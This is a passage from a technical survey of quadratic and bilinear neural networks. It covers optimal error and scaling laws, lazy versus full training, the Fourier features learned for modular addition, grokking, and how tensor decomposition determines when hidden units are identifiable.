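Maillard and colleagues designed a polynomial-time algorithm that seems to reach the best possible error. It repeatedly uses its current errors to form a noisy estimate of T, then corrects the estimate's eigenvalues using the known distribution of the teacher's weights. In tests with 100 and 200 inputs, its error closely matched the best possible one. The nuclear norm gives a higher error because it favours low rank but doesn't use the value of r or the distribution of the eigenvalues.

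The formula for the best error came from the replica method, a technique from statistical physics that usually gives correct answers but does not prove them. Maillard and colleagues also sketched a proof that relied on two conjectures, and Erba and colleagues report that later work completed the proof.

They used gradient descent to train students with as many hidden units as the teacher, which had half as many hidden units as inputs. They drew the students' starting weights from the same distribution as the teacher's weights. Unexpectedly, without label noise or weight decay, a single run had almost exactly twice the best possible error, and averaging the predictions of 64 runs with different starting weights reduced the error to about the best possible value.

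We would expect this if each run ended at a random draw from all the teachers that fit the data, weighted by how likely each was before seeing the data. The average of those teachers is the best prediction, and a single draw is as far from that average as the true teacher is, so its squared error is twice that of the average. It is not known why gradient descent would sample this way. With label noise, the pattern breaks down, and once there are enough examples, all runs end at the same function.

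### Comparison with fixed features

A kernel method combines features that stay fixed during training. For a quadratic target, the natural features are the products of pairs of inputs, and the usual penalty is on the sum of the squared entries of S. Without label noise, the exact fit with the smallest sum of squared entries leaves about 1 − 2n/d² of the squared error. With 2,560 examples and d = 100, that is 49%, whatever the teacher's rank, while the fit with the smallest nuclear norm recovers the 20-neuron teacher. Both methods are linear regressions on the same features, so the difference in error comes entirely from the penalty.

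A neural network can also behave like a kernel method if its weights barely move during training, because its output is then almost linear in the changes to the weights. *Six Lectures on Linearized Neural Networks* (2023) calls this "lazy training" and emphasizes that it results from particular choices of parametrization, and that wide networks don't have to train this way. It describes linearized networks as significantly less powerful than fully trained ones.

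*Limitations of Lazy Training of Two-layers Neural Networks* (2019) proves that when a quadratic network is narrow (k < d), full training can do much better than training a linearized version, even with unlimited data. If the weights start at W₀ and change by a small V, then S changes by W₀ᵀV + VᵀW₀, plus a term quadratic in V that the linearized network ignores. Because k < d, some inputs are perpendicular to all the starting neurons. The first two terms contribute nothing for those inputs, so training cannot change the linearized network's output on them.

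Suppose a linearized network starts with 20 random neurons and 100 inputs. It cannot change the 80 × 80 block of S on the directions perpendicular to those neurons. If the teacher has one neuron in a random direction, about 80% of that neuron's squared length lies in those directions, so the block contains about 0.8² = 64% of the squared size of T. A fully trained network can fit this teacher exactly with only one neuron, because it can turn that neuron to the teacher's direction. The 2019 paper already proves that no bad minimum prevents this when the target has no negative eigenvalues, as described in the section on narrow networks.

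When k ≥ d, the linearized network can also represent any quadratic target, so its only disadvantage is that it needs more examples. The difference is greater for other activation functions. *Bayes-optimal Learning of Deep Random Networks of Extensive-width* (2023) finds that kernel methods are optimal when n is proportional to d. When n is proportional to d², networks begin to learn the whole target, while kernels learn only its quadratic part, which is all there is to learn when the target is quadratic.

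### Power-law teachers and the best amount of weight decay

The teachers above have a definite rank. Real tasks may instead have a few strong directions and a long tail of weak ones. Defilippis, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws and Spectra of Shallow Neural Networks*, study noisy labels from a teacher whose j-th eigenvalue is proportional to j^(−γ), with γ > ½, and a student with k ≥ d. With the best amount of weight decay, the error falls as

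(d/n)^(1 − 1/(2γ))

for n between d and d^(1+2γ), and as d²/n beyond that. No method can improve on these exponents.

The exponent follows from the picture of teacher plus noise. By a standard result on random matrices, a teacher eigenvalue s stands out from the noise δZ only if s > δ. If it does, it appears in T + δZ at s + δ²/s, outside the range from −2δ to 2δ that the noise fills. Since δ shrinks with more examples, the number of eigenvalues that stand out grows in proportion to (n/d)^(1/(2γ)). The remaining error is the sum of the squares of the teacher eigenvalues that don't stand out, which gives the formula. For γ = 1, quadrupling the number of examples doubles the number of directions the student learns and halves its error.

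Defilippis and colleagues split the error into the parts that correspond to these features of the spectrum:

- teacher directions hidden in the noise,
- noise that the student has learned,
- inaccuracies in the teacher directions that it has learned.

The best weight decay sets τ to about 2δ, just enough to cut off the noise. If weight decay is much weaker, the error first falls as n grows, then rises to a peak near n = d², then falls again. Throughout the rise, the student keeps learning new teacher directions, but it also fits noise, which adds more error than the new directions remove. If weight decay is much too strong, all the weights go to zero.

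The theorem does not cover these results, because n is no longer a fixed multiple of d² and the strength of weight decay changes with n and d. Defilippis and colleagues conjecture that the equations still hold, and their simulations with 100 to 800 inputs agree closely with the predicted errors.

### Narrow width as a regularizer

All the exact results so far need k ≥ d. *How Width and Data Shape Generalization Scaling Laws in Quadratic Neural Networks* (Girardin, Troiani and colleagues, 2026) extends the equations to narrower students with the same power-law teachers. The only change to the form of the solution is that S keeps at most the k largest eigenvalues of T + δZ − τI. Limiting the width can therefore remove noise, as weight decay does, but it keeps a fixed number of directions rather than all those above a fixed level.

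When weight decay is weak, the error of a narrow student behaves, up to constant factors, like

k^(−(2γ−1)) + kd/n.

The first term is the part of the teacher that k neurons cannot represent, as in the scaling law of Ben Arous and colleagues. The second is the noise that the student learns, which is proportional to the number of its weights, kd, divided by the number of examples. The formula holds while k is below both d and n/d. The two terms balance at

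k ≈ (n/d)^(1/(2γ)),

which is also the number of teacher directions that stand out from the noise. At this width the error falls with n at the best possible rate, up to n = d^(1+2γ).

With 1,000 inputs, 100,000 examples and γ = 1, and ignoring constant factors, the best width k is about 10, with an error of about 0.1. At k = 100 the student has as many weights as examples, can fit the noise completely, and has an error of about 1. Widening it further lowers the error again, because the solution with the smallest nuclear norm then comes from a larger set of exact fits. But the error levels off at about 0.4 once k reaches roughly 250, so the widest networks remain worse than the one with 10 neurons.

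This advantage depends on poorly tuned weight decay. With the best amount, every student wider than about 10 neurons reaches the same rate, so narrowing the network only makes the model smaller. Girardin and colleagues find that training a student with d neurons and then keeping only the largest eigenvalues of S also reaches the best rate. This pruning needs only one training run, which has no bad local minima, whereas tuning the width or the weight decay may take many runs. The three methods have the same exponents, but their constant factors may differ.

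The exponents depend on the teacher. The best error falls as (d/n)^(3/4) for γ = 2, but only as (d/n)^(1/3) for γ = 0.75. The best width can also depend on details of the data. In an experiment with 400 inputs and γ = 0.6, the best width jumped from narrow to much wider as the label noise decreased.

The theory for k < d is less certain than the theory for wide networks. It uses the replica method because the limit on rank makes the problem non-convex, so the proof of Erba and colleagues no longer applies. It also describes the global minimum, which training might not reach in a narrow network. But in the simulations of Girardin and colleagues, with up to 800 inputs and as few as one hidden unit, gradient-based training ended close to the predicted error. When n is proportional to d², their equations also agree with those Martin and colleagues derived for gradient flow by a different method.

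## Modular addition: a task where the learned features are predicted

So far, the theory has predicted the network matrix S or the test error, but not the individual hidden units, because many sets of units compute the same function. For modular addition, however, theorists can use the training objective alone to derive the form that each hidden unit's weights should take, and then check whether trained networks have it. The task is to add two numbers a and b and keep the remainder after division by a prime p. For p = 7, the answer to 5 + 4 is 2.

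This makes the task a good test for interpretability, because researchers usually don't know in advance what they should find in a trained network. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) describes an early success in which researchers found that a small transformer trained on modular addition computes with waves of different frequencies and combines them using trigonometric identities. The theory of quadratic networks explains why training would favour waves.

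### What one output leaves open

The network's input has 2p entries. They are all zero except for a 1 at position a in the first half and a 1 at position b in the second. There are p outputs, one for each possible answer c, and the largest output is the network's answer. Each hidden unit has weights u for the first number, v for the second and w for the outputs, so the output for answer c is

f_c(a, b) = Σ wᵢ(c)(uᵢ(a) + vᵢ(b))².

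Each output has its own network matrix. The simplest matrix for answer c has the entry ½ wherever it links two numbers whose modular sum is c, and zeros elsewhere. All its eigenvalues are ½ or −½. Because many of them coincide (the case discussed in the first section), its eigenvectors are far from unique. They can be chosen so that each involves a single pair of numbers, or so that each is a wave over all the numbers.

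The difference matters once all p outputs have to share the same hidden units. *Feature emergence via margin maximization* (Morwani, Edelman and colleagues, 2023) gives a construction that memorizes every pair separately with 2p² units, and a wave-based network that needs only 4(p − 1). For p = 71, that is 10,082 units against 280.

### How squared waves add numbers

Gromov (2023), in *Grokking modular arithmetic*, wrote down explicit weights that solve the task. Each unit uses a single frequency j, and all its weights are cosines. With ω = 2πj/p,

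u(a) = cos(ωa + α), v(b) = cos(ωb + β), w(c) = cos(ωc + γ).

Squaring u(a) + v(b) gives u(a)² + v(b)² + 2u(a)v(b). The product term is

2u(a)v(b) = cos(ω(a + b) + α + β) + cos(ω(a − b) + α − β),

and its first part depends on the sum a + b. Multiplying that part by the output weight w(c) gives

½cos(ω(a + b − c) + α + β − γ) + ½cos(ω(a + b + c) + α + β + γ).

If γ = α + β, the phases drop out of the first term, which becomes ½cos(ω(a + b − c)) and is largest when c is the right answer. Every other term still contains α or β. Gromov chooses these phases at random, so over many units the other terms average out while the first terms add up.

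A single frequency gives the right answer the largest output, but when p is large, neighbouring answers score almost as well. Adding all (p − 1)/2 frequencies removes this problem. The table shows cos(ω(a + b − c)) for p = 7.

| Distance of c from the right answer | j = 1 | j = 2 | j = 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.5 |
| 2 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.5 |
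| 3 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.5 |

Random phases cancel the unwanted terms only approximately, but a few well-chosen units can cancel them exactly. If any unit is paired with a second one that has the signs of v and w reversed, the u² and v² terms cancel and the pair computes 4uvw, by the identity that links squared and bilinear units. Morwani and colleagues use four such pairs per frequency, one for each term in the expansion of cos(ω(a + b − c)) into products of sines and cosines.

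*Composing Global Solutions to Reasoning Tasks via Algebraic Objects in Neural Nets* (Tian, 2024) shows that three pairs per frequency are enough. It builds exact solutions by "multiplying" small networks, combining each unit of one with each unit of the other. An unwanted term vanishes in the product if it vanishes in either factor. The sign reversal above is a factor with two units. A factor with three units, whose phases are a third of a turn apart, removes the remaining terms. The product has six squared units per frequency, or three bilinear ones, so a bilinear layer can add modulo 71 with 105 units, three for each of the 35 frequencies.

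### Why the largest margin requires waves

The existence of a wave solution doesn't explain why training would find it. Morwani and colleagues approach this through the margin. For each pair of inputs, they take the amount by which the right output exceeds the largest wrong one, and the margin is the smallest of these amounts. Doubling all the weights multiplies every output by eight, so they compare margins with the overall size of the weights held fixed. They measure that size with the L₂,₃ norm, which is computed by cubing the length of each unit's full list of weights (u, v and w together), adding up the cubes and taking the cube root.

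They proved that with at least 4(p − 1) hidden units, the largest possible margin at norm 1 is

√(2/27) / (√p (p − 1)).

In every network that achieves it, each unit has Gromov's form with a single frequency, waves of equal amplitude in u, v and w, and γ = α + β. Every frequency from 1 to (p − 1)/2 appears in at least one unit.

The proof starts from the average margin over all pairs and all wrong answers. This average is a sum of contributions from the units, and each unit's contribution is a sum over frequencies. Each term in that second sum is the product of the sizes of three waves, one each in u, v and w, times the cosine of α + β − γ. The cosine is largest when γ = α + β.

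Because each frequency contributes a product of three sizes, the best unit also puts all its weight into one frequency. If it split its squared weights equally between two, each product would be (½)^(3/2), or 35%, of the single-frequency value, and the two together would give only 71%.

The smallest margin cannot exceed the average. The network with eight units per frequency makes them equal, because all its wrong outputs tie and every pair has the same margin. (The paper gives the wrong outputs as 0 instead of −½, which doesn't affect the argument.) So this network has the largest possible margin, and any other network that matches it must also consist of the best units. An output that is high for one answer and equal for all others contains every frequency, and each unit supplies only one, so such an output needs units of every frequency. Tian's six-unit construction would also work in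 this proof and reduce the required width to 3(p − 1).

The memorizing network also gives the correct output for every pair, but its margin is smaller. For p = 71, the wave network's margin is about six times as large, even when the memorizing network's weights are scaled as favourably as possible.

The proof depends on the cube in the norm. A unit's output is cubic in its weights, so with this norm, the average margin is the same however the total is divided among the best units. This makes it possible to combine them into a network with equal margins everywhere. The theorem doesn't cover ordinary weight decay, which sums squares instead of cubes.

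### How closely trained networks match

By an earlier theorem, as the penalty on the weights goes to zero, the global minimum of the penalized cross-entropy loss (the usual loss for classification) approaches the largest possible margin. Gradient descent might not find that minimum, so the prediction needs an experimental test.

Morwani and colleagues trained a quadratic network with 500 hidden units on addition modulo 71, with a small penalty on the L₂,₃ norm. The margin approached the predicted maximum. Almost every unit had nearly all of its squared input weight at a single frequency, and the units were spread almost evenly over all 35 frequencies. In a ReLU network with ordinary weight decay, the strongest frequency typically accounted for about 90% of a unit's squared input weight.

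The agreement is looser under other training conditions. Gromov trained with plain gradient descent and no penalty, and found that α + β − γ clustered around zero, as his solution requires. The weights were periodic but noisier than the exact solution, and AdamW came closer to it than gradient descent did. Mohamadi, Li and colleagues (2024) write in *Why Do You Grok?* that, in their experience, gradient descent did not seem to find Gromov's solution. Tian used squared error and ordinary weight decay, and reports that about 95% of the solutions from gradient descent exactly matched his constructions with four or six units per frequency.

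Together, these results support the single-frequency form quite well, but the exact phases and the number of units per frequency depend on the loss and the penalty. Tian's conditions for an exact solution are sufficient but not necessary, so other exact solutions may exist.

### How many examples are needed

The margin theorem assumes that the network trains on all p² pairs, so no unseen pairs remain to test generalization. Mohamadi and colleagues studied smaller training sets. In one version of the task, the network takes three numbers a, b and c as input and should output p if a + b = c and 0 otherwise. There are p³ possible examples.

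Kernel methods that treat all numbers alike provably need a constant fraction of all p³ examples. With fewer, their expected squared error is at least half that of always predicting zero. This is a stronger requirement than on Gaussian data, where kernels only needed more examples than trained networks.

The reason is that the input encoding is symmetric, with 3 no closer to 4 than to 50. For a method that treats all numbers alike, addition is therefore exactly as hard as addition with the numbers randomly permuted. With n examples, a kernel method can only produce combinations of n functions, which don't depend on the labels. The permuted versions of the task span about p³ dimensions, so these combinations cannot closely approximate most of them unless n is of similar size.

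For quadratic networks, the bound is much lower. Suppose a network with at least 8p hidden units fits the training data exactly, and its largest weight is within a constant factor of the smallest possible. Then its error, relative to always predicting zero, is at most a constant times (p²/n)log³n, plus a smaller term. So for large p, about p² examples are enough, up to logarithmic factors. These factors matter in practice, since with a constant of 1 the bound would guarantee nothing for p below about 30,000.

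The experiments are more convincing than the bound. Networks with 4p units generalized from 2p^2.25 examples, which for p = 47 is about 11% of the total. The theorem requires that the largest weight not grow with p, and in these networks it did not, although training needed a small explicit penalty on that weight. Mohamadi and colleagues chose the largest weight as their measure because earlier work had linked AdamW to solutions that keep it small.

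In the usual version of the task, the network sees only a and b and picks one of p answers. Kernel methods again need a constant fraction of the p² examples. Quadratic networks with a nearly maximal margin, measured relative to their largest weight, need about p^(5/3) examples, up to logarithmic factors. For p = 97, that is roughly 2,000 of 9,409 pairs, ignoring constant factors. The comparison is not entirely fair, because the kernel result concerns squared error and the network result concerns wrong answers. A kernel method could have a large squared error and still rank the right answer first, and Mohamadi and colleagues leave open whether this can happen with fewer examples.

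### Delayed generalization

Networks trained on modular addition often fit their training data long before they are accurate on new pairs, and then improve rather suddenly. This delay is called grokking. Gromov observed it in a quadratic network trained by plain gradient descent on 49% of the pairs for p = 97, without the penalty on the weights that some earlier work had suggested was required. He found that adding a penalty usually shortened the delay.

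The difference between kernels and trained networks suggests why the network fits the training set before it generalizes. It may start out in lazy training, when it acts like a kernel method. Mohamadi and colleagues proved that the kernel corresponding to their quadratic network can fit any consistent labels once the width exceeds roughly n/p, up to logarithmic factors. The network can therefore fit the training set in this phase, but it generalizes only after its weights have moved far enough to form new features. *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics* (2023) had already proposed this explanation and supported it on other tasks.

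Mohamadi and colleagues made two observations that are consistent with this account. First, the network's kernel changed very little until the network had fitted the training data, then changed by orders of magnitude more. Second, smaller initial weights, which force the network to change its features before it can fit the data, shortened the delay between fitting and generalizing, and small enough weights removed it. The network did not generalize sooner, however, because training as a whole became slower.

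*Provable Scaling Laws of Feature Emergence from Learning Dynamics of Grokking* (Tian, 2025) describes two stages of training after the output weights have overfitted to random features. The hidden units first learn features independently of each other. Later they interact, and the gradient shifts toward features the network has not yet learned.

### How a unit settles on one frequency

At the start of training, each unit's random weights contain all frequencies. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, analysed how one of them comes to dominate. They used quadratic units with the same weights for both numbers (u = v), small initial weights and all p² pairs. While the outputs are still small, the units don't affect each other, and neither do the frequencies within a unit. Let g be the size of one frequency's wave in the input weights, h its size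 in the output weights, and φ = 2α − γ the amount by which the phases are misaligned. Then, approximately,

dg/dt = 2p·g·h·cos φ, dh/dt = p·g²·cos φ.

The quantity g²h·sin φ stays constant, so the phases must align as the waves grow. The difference h² − g²/2 also stays constant, as in the one-output networks with trainable output weights discussed earlier.

Growth is faster than exponential. If the phases are aligned and g = √2·h, the equations reduce to dh/dt = 2p·h². If one frequency starts 10% larger than another, the smaller one has grown only about elevenfold by the time the larger has grown 1,000-fold. A small initial advantage therefore decides which frequency the unit learns. He et al. proved that when all frequencies start at the same size, the one with the best-aligned phases comes to dominate. Each unit's frequency therefore depends on its random initial weights, although the objective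 determines its form.

If the network uses the same weights for both numbers, then α = β, and one of the unwanted terms in the expansion, ¼cos(ω(2a − c) + α − β), no longer averages out. He et al. show that the outputs then have false peaks at 2a and 2b, half as high as the true one. The network still answers correctly because the true peak is higher.

The standard encoding gives no frequency an advantage. *Alternating Gradient Flows* (2025) studies a quadratic network with a different encoding, where each number is a shifted copy of a fixed pattern that contains some frequencies more strongly than others. The network then learns the frequencies one at a time, pausing near a saddle before each. *Sequential Group Composition* (2026) extends this to longer sequences and other operations, and finds that networks learn the features in order of importance, much as one-output quadratic networks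 learn large eigenvalues first. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) also derives nearly independent equations for the frequencies from statistics of the training data.

### Beyond addition and squared units

The results seem to depend more on the task than on the squaring. He et al. trained a ReLU network with 512 hidden units on addition modulo 23, then replaced the ReLU with a square without retraining. Accuracy stayed at 100%, whereas replacing the ReLU with a cube reduced it to 3.6%, about chance. Because the phases are spread evenly, the odd part of the ReLU cancels across units, and only its even part, half the absolute value, contributes to the answer.

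The margin argument also extends to other groups, which are sets with an operation that can be undone, such as the permutations of five objects. Irreducible representations take the place of frequencies. Each is a way of writing the group's elements as matrices that cannot be split into smaller blocks. Morwani and colleagues proved that, if the group meets a certain condition, each unit in a maximum-margin network uses a single representation and the network as a whole uses every representation except the trivial one. The condition holds for permutations of up to five objects. For five objects, the theorem requires 1,190 hidden units. In an experiment with 2,000 units, the margin approached the predicted maximum and every unit ended up using one representation. For groups that violate the condition, a maximum-margin network may use only some of the representations.

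All these tasks have a symmetry that determines the right set of waves in advance. Gromov's formula also covers functions such as a² + b² modulo p, once the inputs are relabeled. He had no formula for multiplication, although networks learned it, and *Grokking Modular Polynomials* (2024) later gave one. Some other simple functions are hard both to analyze and to learn. For a³ + ab² + b modulo p, Gromov's networks never exceeded 1% accuracy on new pairs, even after training on 90% of the table, and he knew of no way to predict which functions a given network will learn.

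## Several outputs: the bilinear layer as a third-order tensor

Most of the results so far concern networks with one output. The networks for modular addition had p outputs, but the symmetry of that task made them manageable. A bilinear layer in a transformer usually has hundreds of outputs. It computes one quadratic form per output, and training cannot adjust these forms independently because they all use the same hidden units. This sharing makes training harder to analyse, but it can also make the hidden units identifiable, meaning that the function determines their weights up to trivial changes such as reordering the units.

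### A stack of matrices built from the same vectors

In a quadratic network with m outputs, unit i has a vector of input weights wᵢ and a vector of output weights pᵢ, with one entry pᵢ(a) for each output a. The matrix for output a is

Bₐ = p₁(a)w₁w₁ᵀ + … + pₖ(a)wₖwₖᵀ.

Every output uses the same vectors w₁, …, wₖ, with different coefficients. Stacking the m matrices gives a third-order tensor, an array of numbers with three indices instead of a matrix's two. Unit i adds pᵢ(a)wᵢ(s)wᵢ(t) to the entry for output a and inputs s and t. The array of all these products is the outer product pᵢ ⊗ wᵢ ⊗ wᵢ, so the whole tensor is

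p₁ ⊗ w₁ ⊗ w₁ + … + pₖ ⊗ wₖ ⊗ wₖ.

A sum of this kind is a canonical polyadic (CP) decomposition, and a tensor's rank is the smallest number of terms that can produce it. In *Identifiability of Deep Polynomial Neural Networks*, Usevich, Borsoi and colleagues (2025) use the fact that the hidden units of a quadratic network are unique exactly when the CP decomposition of its tensor is unique.

In a bilinear layer, unit i adds pᵢ ⊗ lᵢ ⊗ rᵢ to the tensor. As with one output, the function depends only on the symmetric part of each matrix B₁, …, Bₘ in the stack. The interaction matrix for an output direction u is the weighted sum u(1)B₁ + … + u(m)Bₘ.

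With one output, d units with quadratic activations can produce any symmetric matrix. With several outputs, a layer of realistic size cannot produce every set of symmetric matrices. A layer with 768 inputs and 768 outputs, as in a small language model, computes 768 quadratic forms. Each form has 768 × 769/2 = 295,296 free coefficients, for a total of about 227 million, but a bilinear layer with the usual 4 × 768 = 3,072 hidden units has only about 7 million weights. A random set of 768 quadratic forms therefore has zero probability of being one that the layer can compute.

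The course of training is also harder to follow. With one output and output weights of 1, S obeys an equation that involves no other property of the weights. With several outputs and fixed output weights, gradient flow changes Bₐ at a rate that depends on the matrices

Σ pᵢ(a)pᵢ(b)wᵢwᵢᵀ

for all pairs of outputs a and b. B₁, …, Bₘ do not generally determine these matrices, so two networks that start with the same function can learn differently.

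### Two outputs that share two units

The two-input example from the first section shows why the outputs can't be treated one at a time. Its matrix, with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2), is now B₁. One of the many pairs of neurons that compute it gives

output 1 = ½(2x₁ + x₂)² + (3/2)x₂².

Let a second output use the same two units, but with the opposite sign for the second one:

output 2 = ½(2x₁ + x₂)² − (3/2)x₂².

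Its matrix B₂ has rows (2, 1) and (1, −1). The eigenvectors of B₁ lie at 45 and −45 degrees to the first axis, and those of B₂ at about 17 and −73 degrees. The units' weight vectors lie at about 27 and 90 degrees. Diagonalizing each matrix expresses the corresponding output exactly as a combination of squares, but the two decompositions use four squares where the network has two, and none of the four is a hidden unit. The eigenvectors of a symmetric matrix are perpendicular, so they can't match the units' weight vectors, which are not.

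Combining the outputs does reveal the units. Their sum is (2x₁ + x₂)² and their difference is 3x₂², both single squares. Every linear combination of B₁ and B₂ that isn't a multiple of one of these has rank two. Any two-unit network that computes both outputs must build B₁ and B₂ from two single squares that are themselves linear combinations of B₁ and B₂. It therefore has to use these two units, so the second output removes the rotation freedom that the first one left.

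Pearce and colleagues also describe a method for finding important output directions when none is known in advance. It flattens each matrix into a row of numbers and applies a singular value decomposition to the resulting table. In this example, the method returns multiples of 0.82B₁ + 0.57B₂ and 0.82B₂ − 0.57B₁. Both have rank two, so the method doesn't isolate the units either. It can't, because the matrices it returns are always perpendicular when treated as lists of numbers, and the units' matrices are not.

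If the units' weight vectors were perpendicular, all the matrices would have the same eigenvectors, and diagonalizing one matrix with distinct nonzero eigenvalues would be enough to find the units. But at most d nonzero vectors can be mutually perpendicular in d dimensions, and a standard layer has about four times as many hidden units as inputs, so its weight vectors can't all be perpendicular.

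### Do the landscape theorems survive?

The theorem that d hidden units rule out spurious valleys applies only to networks with one output. Different outputs may need different eigenvectors, and d units are too few to represent them all.

A more general theorem by Venturi and colleagues from 2018 does cover several outputs. It applies to any loss that is convex in the network's outputs, including the squared error and the logistic loss, and to almost any distribution of data. The output weights are trainable and there is no weight decay. For squared units, the theorem rules out spurious valleys if

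k ≥ d(d + 1)/2.

The proof constructs a path to a global minimum in two stages:

1. If some units' squares are linear combinations of the others, the path transfers their output weights to those others without changing the function. The redundant units then have no effect, so their input weights can move freely until the squares of all the units together span every quadratic form.
2. The input weights now stay fixed while the output weights move in a straight line to their best values. Each output has its own weights on a complete set of quadratic forms, so this is a convex problem, and the loss never rises along the line.

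Both stages also work for bilinear units, because products of two weighted sums span the quadratic forms too.

For d = 768, the required width is 295,296, about 96 times the 3,072 units of a standard layer. A layer four times as wide as its input meets the condition only if the input has at most seven dimensions. Another version of the theorem requires only as many units as training examples, but it would cover a standard layer only when there are at most 3,072 examples.

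The condition is sufficient but may be far from necessary, so a standard layer may have no spurious valleys or bad local minima even though it doesn't meet the condition. With one output, for example, the same general theorem requires d(d + 1)/2 units, although d are enough. The counterexamples by Venturi and colleagues apply only up to d − 1 units, here 767, so neither result covers a width of 3,072.

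The convexity argument that Arjevani and colleagues use for narrow one-output networks comes closer to a negative answer. The argument also applies to a thin set of tensors, so for the standard layer, some convex function of the tensor's entries has spurious valleys. But real data might never produce such a function. With the squared error, for example, the inputs' fourth moments define the same distance for every output, which greatly restricts the possible losses.

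Even a width of 295,296 would not guarantee that gradient descent succeeds. With weight decay and trainable output weights, the origin is a strict local minimum at any width, as in the one-output case. In a transformer, a bilinear layer's output usually passes through more layers before the loss is computed, so the loss is generally not convex in that output.

### Finding the closest tensor of low rank

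A student with too few units can only approximate its target. For Gaussian inputs and centred networks with one output, the best student keeps the eigenvalues of the target's matrix with the largest absolute values, which are easy to compute. With several outputs, the best student's tensor is the closest one to the target's that k units can produce.

Finding even the best single squared unit for d given quadratic forms is NP-hard, whereas for one quadratic form it requires only one eigenvector. Hillar and Lim (2009), in *Most tensor problems are NP-hard*, proved that finding the closest rank-one tensor to a third-order tensor is NP-hard, even when the tensor is symmetric in all three indices. The result for squared units follows because the closest rank-one tensor to a symmetric tensor can be chosen to be symmetric, which gives it the form of a squared unit. The paper also extends an argument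 that Håstad published in 1990 to show that computing a tensor's rank over the real numbers is NP-hard.

These are worst-case results, so they don't show that the targets which occur in practice are hard. They also leave room for good approximate solutions. Hillar and Lim study a closely related quantity, the spectral norm, which measures how well a tensor matches its best rank-one term. They rule out efficient algorithms only for very small relative errors, about 1/(2N²) for an input of size N. Their theorems don't exclude an efficient algorithm that gets within 1%.

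Sometimes there is no closest tensor to find. Suppose a quadratic network with two inputs and two units should output 2x₁x₂ and x₁². For any large number N, the first unit can compute (x₁ + x₂/N)² with output weights N and 1, and the second x₁² with output weights −N and 0. The outputs are then

2x₁x₂ + x₂²/N and x₁² + 2x₁x₂/N + x₂²/N².

The errors go to zero as N grows, but no two-unit network reaches the target exactly. An exact fit would need two squares that are linear combinations of 2x₁x₂ and x₁² and are not multiples of each other, but the only squares among these combinations are multiples of x₁². The loss therefore has no minimum, and it approaches zero only if some weights grow without limit.

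A bilinear layer avoids the problem here, because one unit can compute x₁x₂ and another can compute x₁². But with four inputs and the targets x₁x₄ + x₂x₃ and x₁x₂, two bilinear units can also get arbitrarily close to an exact fit without reaching it.

De Silva and Lim, in *Tensor rank and the ill-posedness of the best low-rank approximation problem*, proved that the third-order tensors without a best rank-two approximation fill a region of positive volume, as long as each of the three dimensions is at least two. In one tensor space, no rank-three tensor has a best rank-two approximation. Using a different measure of distance does not, in general, guarantee that a best approximation exists. This problem never arises for matrices or for rank-one approximations. Weight decay also removes it from training, because penalizing very large weights guarantees that a minimum exists.

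Algorithms can find the units when the target has a suitable exact decomposition. In the two-output example above, this can be done by finding the numbers t at which B₂ − tB₁ has rank below two. These are t = 1 and t = −1, and the resulting matrices are multiples of the two units' squares. Finding t is a generalized eigenvalue problem, which standard algorithms can solve. *Canonical polyadic decomposition of third-order tensors* (2013) reduces a much wider class of exact decompositions to such problems. But these algorithms start from the tensor itself, so they don't show whether gradient descent finds the same units from examples.

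### When the function determines the hidden units

A third-order tensor often has only one decomposition into the fewest possible rank-one terms, whereas a matrix has many. *Low-Rank Tensor Decompositions for the Theory of Neural Networks* (2025) emphasizes that this difference matters for interpretability. If the decomposition is unique, reading the network unit by unit doesn't involve an arbitrary choice among equivalent descriptions.

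The best-known condition for uniqueness comes from a theorem by Joseph Kruskal. It uses a strict version of rank. The Kruskal rank of a list of vectors is the largest number q such that *every* choice of q vectors from the list is linearly independent. If two vectors in the list are parallel, for example, the Kruskal rank is at most 1, however large the ordinary rank is. Let κ(P), κ(L) and κ(R) be the Kruskal ranks of the vectors pᵢ, lᵢ and rᵢ. The decomposition p₁ ⊗ l₁ ⊗ r₁ + … + pₖ ⊗ lₖ ⊗ rₖ is unique, up to reordering the terms and rescaling the vectors within each term, if

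κ(P) + κ(L) + κ(R) ≥ 2k + 2.

For squared units, lᵢ and rᵢ are both wᵢ. In the two-output example, the input weight vectors point along (2, 1) and (0, 1), which are not parallel, so κ(L) = κ(R) = 2. The output weight vectors, (½, ½) and (3/2, −3/2), are not parallel either, so κ(P) = 2. The sum is 6, which equals 2k + 2. If we drop the second output, the output weights become single numbers, κ(P) falls to 1, and the sum falls to 5, which is too small. The same happens if the second output is a multiple of the first, because it adds no information.

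Usevich and colleagues show that if a quadratic network has at least two outputs and between 2 and d hidden units, its function determines those units for almost all weights. So a second output is usually enough to remove the rotation freedom. If a student and a teacher have the same number of hidden units and the teacher meets Kruskal's condition, a student that computes the teacher's function on all inputs must have the teacher's individual units, up to order and scale.

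This conclusion fails if the student has one spare unit. Usevich and colleagues prove that adding a hidden unit always creates infinitely many ways to compute the same function. In the simplest, the extra unit has zero output weights and arbitrary input weights. A trained layer may well be wider than its function requires, and this can be difficult to check because computing tensor rank is NP-hard in general.

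Adding outputs doesn't always make it possible to identify a network's neurons. The first section described a network with three neurons, (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). Their squares span all quadratic forms in two variables, as do the squares of almost any other three neurons. A network with those other neurons can therefore compute the same outputs, however many there are.

If output 2 in the example were almost a multiple of output 1, the units would still be unique, but a tiny error in the two matrices could change them a lot.

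### How wide can an identifiable layer be?

Kruskal's condition is sufficient but not necessary in general, as *A concise proof of Kruskal's theorem on tensor decomposition* (2009) notes. It is also slow to check for particular weights, because it requires testing many subsets of vectors. Researchers therefore often look for widths at which the decomposition is unique for almost all weights. For squared units with 768 inputs and 768 outputs, Kruskal's theorem guarantees this for widths up to 1,151. A stronger bound in *Generic uniqueness conditions for the canonical polyadic decomposition and INDSCAL* (Domanov and De Lathauwer, 2014) raises the limit to 1,496.

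The table compares these widths with the others for a quadratic network of this size. Its fourth row comes from counting parameters. Each squared unit has 768 input weights and 768 output weights, but only 1,535 free parameters, because a change in the scale of the input weights can be offset in the output weights. A network with fewer than 147,745 units therefore has too few free parameters to represent every set of 768 quadratic forms.

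| 768 inputs and 768 outputs | Squared hidden units |
|---|---|
| Units unique for almost all weights, by Kruskal's theorem | up to 1,151 |
| The same, by Domanov and De Lathauwer's bound | up to 1,496 |
| Usual width of a layer | 3,072 |
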